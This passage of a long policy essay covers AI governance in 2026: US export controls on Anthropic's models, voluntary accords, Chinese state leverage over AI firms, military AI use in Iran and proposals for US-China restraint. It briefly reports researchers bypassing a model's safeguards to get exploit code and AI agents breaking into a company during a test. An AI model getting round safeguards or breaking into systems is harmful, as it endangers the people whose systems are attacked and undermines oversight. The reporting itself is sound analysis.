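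An earlier draft went further. Trump rejected it hours before he planned to sign it on 21 May, reportedly after his former AI adviser, the investor David Sacks, raised concerns, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

Ten days after signing the voluntary version, the administration imposed a licence requirement on one company anyway. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and had also given a few partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that led it to switch off both models worldwide. The department often uses private letters to tell exporters that they need a licence to sell chips or machinery to particular buyers. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, this letter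 was unprecedented in breadth because it covered every foreign national in the world.

The letter cited two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the Commerce Department demand a licence when goods might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The department had never used its power over emerging technologies before, an expert told Reuters in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The department's authority was doubtful because it had said in three published opinions since 2009 that using software over the internet is not an export.

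The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and write code that exploited one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a Chinese model, could find the same flaws. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes controls on models that add to what an attacker can already do from controls on any model with a dangerous ability. Anthropic's finding is a strong objection to the first kind but irrelevant to the second, which could cover nearly every frontier model. The government did not publish a standard, so other developers could not tell which kind they faced.

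People involved also disagree about whether Anthropic had a chance to act before the government imposed export controls. In *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026), Michael says the company refused to pull back the model and was under export controls within two hours. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) mentions no earlier request, only a letter that arrived at 5:21 pm without details of the concern. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the model's release. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked the department whether it had first requested a voluntary pause.

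On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks, work with the government on rules for these and future models, and report malicious use. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if it failed to do so.

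Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often, so the settlement inconveniences ordinary customers too.

### From a request to an accord

OpenAI changed its plans without receiving such a letter. At the government's request, it postponed the public launch of GPT-5.6 and released the model on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The request had no legal force, but OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a competitor. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal". By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) was calling the arrangement a de facto licensing system, even though the government had not published the framework.

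On 29 September AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. On 3 December the White House set deadlines for some of these commitments, Reuters reported. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

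Officials have said openly how they might treat a company that does not cooperate. In October the Pentagon's Emil Michael, who is also a vice chair of the White House's AI task force, said in an interview that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports that he also vowed to use a range of other executive powers.

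This threat works even if a court would eventually reject it. Judge Lin's final ruling came six months after the ban on Anthropic, and a frontier model loses its lead much sooner than that. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the June controls, but the government lifted them within three weeks. A company facing such a threat has good reason to settle, so the limits of the government's power may stay unclear for some time.

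### What the government needs from the companies

Officials forced a model off the market within hours, but they could not have built a replacement. They need the industry's help even to judge what a model can do. CAISI tests frontier models before release under agreements with their developers, and Hoefer asks whether agencies know enough to tell when a model gives attackers new options. In the June settlement, Anthropic offered the government its technical staff and a large amount of compute for such tests. The Atomic Energy Commission was in a much stronger position because it had its own laboratories and paid many of the country's best reactor scientists.

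The scarcity of experts also limits how harsh government controls can be. The letter of 12 June applied to foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff, who could no longer use the models their employer had built. An analysis in Lawfare argues that such a rule would eventually make it very hard for American developers to get the foreign talent they depend on. The government exempted those employees two weeks later.

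The way the Pentagon enforced its own ban showed that it depended on Claude. It gave itself up to 180 days to remove a product that Hegseth had called a significant risk. Just after the ban, according to Lin's order, officials told Anthropic that they were "very close" to a contract, and by August the government was discussing the use of Mythos in sensitive work. But in October Michael said that Anthropic's return to the Pentagon was not up for discussion, which suggests that dependence on a single supplier fades once others can do the job.

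### Money in the November elections

AI companies and their investors also tried to influence who writes the laws. Leading the Future, a campaign group whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised about $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group, Public First Action, which supports stronger safety rules. Together these sums equal about 0.05% of private investment in American AI companies in 2025, so the industry could have spent far more.

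In November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. According to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, in the newsletter Transformer, the industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups favouring safety rules did well, but AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The results are weak evidence about how much campaign spending affects elections, because in a landslide a group's record depends a good deal on how many of its candidates belong to the winning party.

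The elections matter more for what Congress may do next. According to Transformer, strong AI legislation has become much more likely, although President Trump would have to sign it. A new law could give the Commerce Department clear authority over access to models, which would make its threats more credible. It could also set conditions on that authority, which Anthropic and several of its critics in government say they want. Companies would then lose some freedom but know the rules in advance.

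### How Beijing directs its AI firms and depends on them

According to *AI's new gatekeepers* (Li, 2026), the Chinese government also wants a say in when companies release frontier systems and who may use them. It meets much less resistance than the US government when it punishes a company. In November 2020, Chinese regulators stopped the financial technology company Ant Group from going public two days before its shares were due to trade, shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them in a speech. Anthropic, by contrast, sold shares while it was suing the US government. Chinese state investors also hold 1% stakes, known as golden shares, in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba. These stakes can come with a board seat, which lets officials influence decisions before the company makes them.

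Chinese officials have also tried to influence how companies build AI, with less success. The Financial Times reported in August 2025, citing unnamed sources, that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips after it released R1 that January. The training kept failing, even with Huawei's engineers on site, so DeepSeek returned to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's to run the model. If the report is accurate, the government's preference delayed the model and changed some of the hardware, but DeepSeek was still building the usual kind of language model.

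The Chinese government depends on these firms for much the same reasons as the US government. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and no state laboratory had produced anything comparable. Within weeks of R1's release, city governments and hospitals were installing DeepSeek's models. The government also saw that its campaign against technology companies from 2020 to 2022 had frightened investors, and it began to court the same companies again as the economy slowed. In February 2025 Xi Jinping held a public meeting with leading entrepreneurs, including Jack Ma and DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng.

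Like the US government, the Chinese Communist Party can overrule any one company but needs the industry as a whole. An American company, however, can challenge the government in court and sometimes win.

### Who chose the targets in Iran?

The American and Israeli war against Iran began on 28 February 2026, the day after President Trump told the government to stop using Claude. The US military has confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the war, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Palantir's Maven system helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, Newsweek reported in November. One American strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

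The cause of that strike is disputed. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Maven reportedly used Claude at the time, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. His statement is believable because the court found that Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used its model.

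Both the military and Amodei say that people make the final decisions, but their statements do not establish how carefully those people could check the software's output. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Fifty officers sharing the work equally around the clock would each have had 72 minutes per target, while ten would have had only 14. The military has not published how many officers did this work, and analysts may have checked many of the targets before the war.

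It is much clearer that commanders decided to use AI in this way. Anthropic's contract prohibited lethal autonomous warfare, but a strike that a person approves is not autonomous in the usual sense, so the Pentagon could have used Claude to help select targets without breaking the company's limits. The president's ban did not keep Claude out of the war either, because the military still had months to remove it. A developer that objected could have done little except refuse to supply the next version.

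### What each episode changed

| Episode | Release date | Permitted uses | Systems built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon dispute | No change | The Pentagon excluded Claude and demanded "any lawful use" from other suppliers | No known change |
| Order of 2 June | Developers may delay a release by up to 30 days while officials test the model | Officials help choose the first users | No known change |
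| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Offline for nearly three weeks | Tighter limits on cybersecurity requests | A new filter around the same model |
| GPT-5.6 | Public launch postponed | Only approved partners at first | No known change |
| White House Accord | No change so far | No change so far | New safety teams and audits, with no known effect on models |
| DeepSeek and Huawei's chips | Reportedly delayed | No change | The same kind of model, run on different chips |

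Governments have had more power than companies over when models are released and who may use them, but companies have kept control of what they build. The new filter on Fable 5 is the closest to an exception. It changes what customers can do with the product, but Anthropic added it to a finished model in about two weeks.

This may be partly because companies had designed most of the models of 2026 before these disputes began, so any effect on design would take longer to appear. A developer that expects the government to hold back models with strong hacking skills might train its next model to be less capable at hacking, or keep its best model for its own use and release a weaker one. Outsiders would find either change hard to detect.

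The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required an American company to get a permit before it started building a reactor, when it could still choose another design. The US government now intervenes in AI after a developer has spent the money and made the main technical choices. The standards due in January 2027 could change that if they apply to training as well as release.

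## Can rival powers agree to leave a technology undeveloped?

An agreement to leave a technology undeveloped has to take effect before anyone builds the technology, and each rival has to believe the others will comply. In 1946, the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on international control of the atomic bomb, but both later gave up using nuclear explosions for mining and construction. These explosions used much the same devices as the bomb, so physics alone cannot explain why the first effort failed and the second succeeded.

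### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 a group of American advisers, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, concluded that inspections could not keep atomic energy peaceful. If countries could legally run their own enrichment plants, inspectors would have to work out what each country intended to do with the uranium. The advisers wanted an international authority to own the uranium mines and run every dangerous plant itself. Any enrichment plant run by a country would then break the rules, whatever its stated purpose.

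Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the American plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He added that no country should be able to veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs, but only after the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban atomic bombs and destroy existing ones within three months, then agree on controls. In December the UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still had effectively no chance of being adopted, because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council.

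The United States had about nine bombs at the time, and no other country had any. This monopoly gave the Americans something to offer but made the offer hard to accept, because the Soviet Union would have had to stop its own programme and admit foreign inspectors while the United States was still armed. If the Americans had then broken their promise to disarm, the Soviet Union would have had no bomb and no quick way to get one. Gromyko's version had a similar flaw for the United States, which would have had to destroy its bombs before anyone could check what Soviet scientists were doing.

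In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe treat the Baruch Plan as evidence that governments will seriously consider radical forms of control, even though mistrust between the superpowers defeated it. A fairer timetable might not have saved the plan, because Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945 and may have been unwilling to stop on any terms.

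### What ended peaceful nuclear explosions

American and Soviet engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions as a very cheap substitute for dynamite. The American programme, Project Plowshare, began in 1957 and carried out 27 tests between 1961 and 1973. It aimed to dig harbours and canals and to release natural gas from rock. In 1962 one explosion in Nevada left a crater about 390 metres wide and 100 metres deep. The Soviet programme was much larger, with 124 explosions between 1965 and 1988. Soviet engineers used them to map rock layers, create underground storage and increase the output of oil and gas wells. In 1966 they used one to put out a gas fire in Uzbekistan that had burned for almost three years.

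Treaties restricted peaceful nuclear explosions long before one banned them. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited explosions that spread radioactive debris across a border, which made it very difficult to dig large canals this way. A treaty signed in 1976 limited each peaceful explosion to 150 kilotons. In the Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, the parties promised to share the benefits of such explosions. Only the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibited them altogether, and it has never taken effect.

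Cost and public opposition ended the American programme, whose last test came 23 years before that ban. Nuclear explosions in New Mexico and Colorado released gas, but the gas was slightly radioactive and the method was too expensive to compete. Iñupiat villagers and biologists had already helped stop a plan to blast a harbour in Alaska, and in 1974 Colorado's voters gave themselves a veto over further explosions. Politics mattered more in the Soviet Union, where the explosions stopped as Mikhail Gorbachev sought an end to nuclear testing and people grew more afraid of radiation after the Chernobyl accident.

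Treaties probably made it harder to revive either programme, but they did not lead a government to give up something it badly wanted. The superpowers kept testing weapons for years after they lost interest in digging canals with nuclear explosives. China, which had joined the field late, argued for an exemption for peaceful explosions until the last months of the test-ban negotiations in 1996.

Negotiators could not simply exempt peaceful nuclear explosions, because a device that digs a canal can also destroy a city. India had called its 1974 nuclear test peaceful. The difficulty of separating peaceful from military uses had earlier led Oppenheimer's group to propose taking enrichment away from governments, and this problem is much worse for AI.

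### Safety devices that rivals could share

Rivals can also cooperate by helping each other avoid accidents. Jeffrey Ding's *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) finds that nuclear rivals could share simple safety technology more easily than complex systems. In the early 1960s the United States told the Soviet Union about its permissive action links, locks that stop anyone from arming a weapon without a code. Soviet engineers could use the idea without seeing an American bomb.

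More complex systems require engineers to work side by side, because much of what they know is not in any manual. This takes trust, and it may reveal how the weapons themselves work. American and Chinese weapons laboratories began exchanges in the 1990s but ended them after American accusations of spying.

The United States could warn China in a few pages that a certain kind of training makes AI models deceptive. Helping a Chinese company train a model that doesn't deceive people would require revealing much more about how American companies train models, and some of those methods would also make the Chinese model more capable.

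### A ban on large training runs

The most detailed proposal to leave an AI technology undeveloped comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China halt work towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Other countries would join in return for security and access to AI, or under pressure from sanctions.

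The agreement would limit the number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model. It would also ban anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. The last column of the table shows how long 16 H100s would need if they ran at half their top speed for 8-bit arithmetic.

| Operations in the training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
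| Fewer than 10²² | No approval needed | Up to a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring | A week to two years |
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited | More than two years |

These limits are strict. Training DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations as the agreement would allow. People could keep using existing models, though, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

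Intelligence agencies and police would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. Inspectors would then need continuing physical access to the chips to check whether their owners were training new models or only running old ones. New chips are easier to track because few factories make them.

The agreement would also ban research towards more capable general models. Better methods have cut the operations needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year, according to research Scher and colleagues cite. At that rate, in a little over four years a developer could use only 10²² operations to match the ability of a model trained today with the largest permitted run. Sixteen H100s could perform that many operations in a week, without anyone's approval. A limit on computation therefore cannot last for decades unless research slows too.

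### An AI cartel

Papers from Perry World House, a global affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania, have raised the idea of an "AI cartel". If it worked like the nuclear suppliers' cartel, the leading countries would keep developing AI but agree on what to withhold from everyone else. Members would therefore give up much less than under MIRI's agreement, but the technology would remain undeveloped only in other countries.

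Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China halted development without enforcing the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. To sustain a long halt, both would have to keep chips and chipmaking equipment away from countries that refused to join.

An AI cartel would also have to stop companies from publishing model weights, a practice that helps Chinese companies win users abroad. Beijing would want something in return, most obviously advanced chips. But Washington restricts those chips because it sees China as a rival, so it would have to treat China as a partner before the cartel had shown that it could work.

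### Slowing down by no more than the lead

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei (2026) argues for slowing AI development without waiting for an agreement with China. His first reason is that AI now does much of the work of building the next generation of AI, so progress has sped up sharply since the summer. His second is that in July a large group of OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. He fears that a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

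Amodei's plan, published in September, has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic has agreed to do this regardless of what its competitors decide. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with their governments' help. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it making models safer, but he does not want to stop training models.

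However, Amodei says that American companies should slow down by no more than their lead over Chinese projects (quoted and criticised in Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). That lead is about seven months, less than the year or two that Amodei wants. He would make up some of the difference by slowing China through a ban on sales of chips and chipmaking equipment and a crackdown on companies that train models on American models' output. Strict enforcement of chip controls might add about five months in 2027. That would bring the total to about a year, on the generous assumption that a delay in compute delays models by the same amount.

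*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". It proposes a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one. Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day wait.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considers this far too little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) predicts that the longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Both estimates are uncertain and come from the group's own model. Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years, longer than the American lead allows. He argues that the United States should pause research now to show China that it is serious, then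 negotiate a deal, and resume only if China is determined to race.

The disagreement depends on how long safety research takes. American companies could accept a delay of two to five months without China's agreement, because it is shorter than their seven-month lead. If safety research takes ten years, they need an agreement with China no matter how well the chip controls work.

In September, neither government accepted the case for slowing down. The US Treasury's position was "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay further proof that the United States sought "technological hegemony". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted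 China's eventual cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. The Soviet Union had a similar complaint about the Baruch Plan, which would have let the Americans keep their bombs until they were satisfied with the controls.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

The two presidents have nevertheless made some small agreements on AI. In September they agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Amodei describes the channel as a hotline for reporting incidents. They also created a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

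Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they also agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without settling on a definition.

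The military promise covers more than the one Xi made with President Biden in 2024, which applied only to the decision to use nuclear weapons. But its scope is unclear because Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions", which would exclude many decisions. He described no way to check compliance. The American strikes on Iran would probably have satisfied the promise, since the military says people made the final decisions. The promise also restricts only how armies use AI, so it would not stop anyone from developing the technology.

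These agreements resemble the simple safety measures that Ding found easiest to share. A hotline reveals little about how a model works, and both governments presumably want to keep control of their own weapons. Neither government had to slow down its AI companies. The United States tightened its chip controls in the same week. Analysts told the Singaporean broadcaster CNA that this could test the improvement in relations (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

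### Could a country cheat?

A hidden data centre could break MIRI's limit quickly. If they again ran at half speed, 2,048 H100s, as many chips as DeepSeek used for V3, would reach 10²⁴ operations in under six days. They would need only about three megawatts of electricity, which would be easy to conceal, and would amount to about 0.2% of the restricted chips that Nanos and colleagues think are already in China.

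But a run just over the limit would only produce a model similar to those people already have. A run a thousand times larger would take the same hidden chips about 16 years. To finish it in six months, a government would need around 64,000 H100s, 90 megawatts of power and engineers who kept quiet. Satellites, electricity records and informers have a reasonable chance of exposing a project of that size. The agreement can therefore tolerate some small violations, as long as training methods do not improve much.

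Hidden research is harder to rule out, because a better training method may start as one person's idea. Scher and colleagues reply that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods. This argument was more convincing in November 2025 than it is now, because AI does a growing share of the research. Scher and colleagues concede that once AI can automate much of its own development, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which would require more invasive monitoring. Governments that wait longer would have to inspect more of everyone's computing.

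Companies have the same problem on a smaller scale. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build tools for slowing development if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). Leicht and Singer (2026) note in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that the industry has not agreed on what a slower pace means. It could mean limiting models' abilities, compute, or the share of resources that goes into new systems. The science of checking such promises is still at an early stage. Evaluators inside a company could help, but China and the United States are unlikely to trust each other's evaluators.

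### Would a halt favour whoever is ahead?

A halt that left the chips where they are would preserve the American lead in compute. American companies could run far more copies of existing models than Chinese companies could, and they would be better placed to restart if the agreement collapsed. The Chinese government has reason to suspect that a halt is meant to preserve this lead, because Anthropic has argued that democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI.

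MIRI's plan partly meets this objection, because both countries would have the same limit on new models and would govern the agreement together. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the plan's drawbacks. Amodei's plan cannot be defended in the same way, because it is meant to preserve that lead until China agrees to coordinate. For an agreement to last, the United States may have to give up some of its advantage, for example by offering licensed chips for monitored data centres in China.

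A large American lead could also provoke China, as the Cairo Review warned in the case of Taiwan. Bauschard (2026) argues in *The Race to What?* that Beijing might see such a lead as a sign that its time to act is running out. Amodei fears that a Chinese lead would let China dominate democracies militarily. Either fear could lead a government to negotiate, but it could also convince the government that stopping would be too dangerous.

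### When each view of power expects an agreement

The four views of what shapes technology imply different conditions for restraint, and different evidence would count in its favour.

| View | When rivals should agree | What would make agreement on AI more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry leaves little choice | The technology gives little advantage, or each side can catch cheating in time | A joint trial in which inspectors find deliberately hidden chips |
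| The strongest states decide | Both fear the spread of the technology more than they fear each other | The United States and China jointly withhold a dangerous capability from other countries |
| Firms and investors decide | Limits apply to every leading company, or products are unprofitable | Competitors in both countries accept the same evaluators and a measurable limit |
| The technology sets its own course | The technology disappoints, or needs equipment that few can make | Progress slows sharply when compute stops growing |

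Peaceful nuclear explosions met several of these conditions, because they offered little military advantage, made no money and worked worse than their supporters had hoped. Advanced AI meets almost none of them. The condition for companies may be the closest to being met. Anthropic said in June that it expected to slow down or pause if others at the frontier verifiably did so, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. It added that this would require several well-funded laboratories in more than one country to take part.

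A verification trial would be the most useful next step, since every broad proposal depends on verification and neither government would have to slow down first. Each country could hide a few groups of chips on its own territory and let the other's inspectors look for them. If inspectors found nine out of ten groups, they would exceed even the 80% detection rate needed in the race game when a lead is very valuable, and the case for an agreement would be much stronger. Finding three out of ten would suggest that neither side could safely stop.

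Evidence of danger could matter as much as evidence of compliance. Singer thinks China's opposition could change if Chinese companies saw signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. China would show signs of such a change if it used the new hotline to report a serious incident in enough technical detail for American researchers to reproduce the problem. If the two governments use the hotline only for diplomatic courtesies, the 2026 agreements will have done little to prepare for a larger one.
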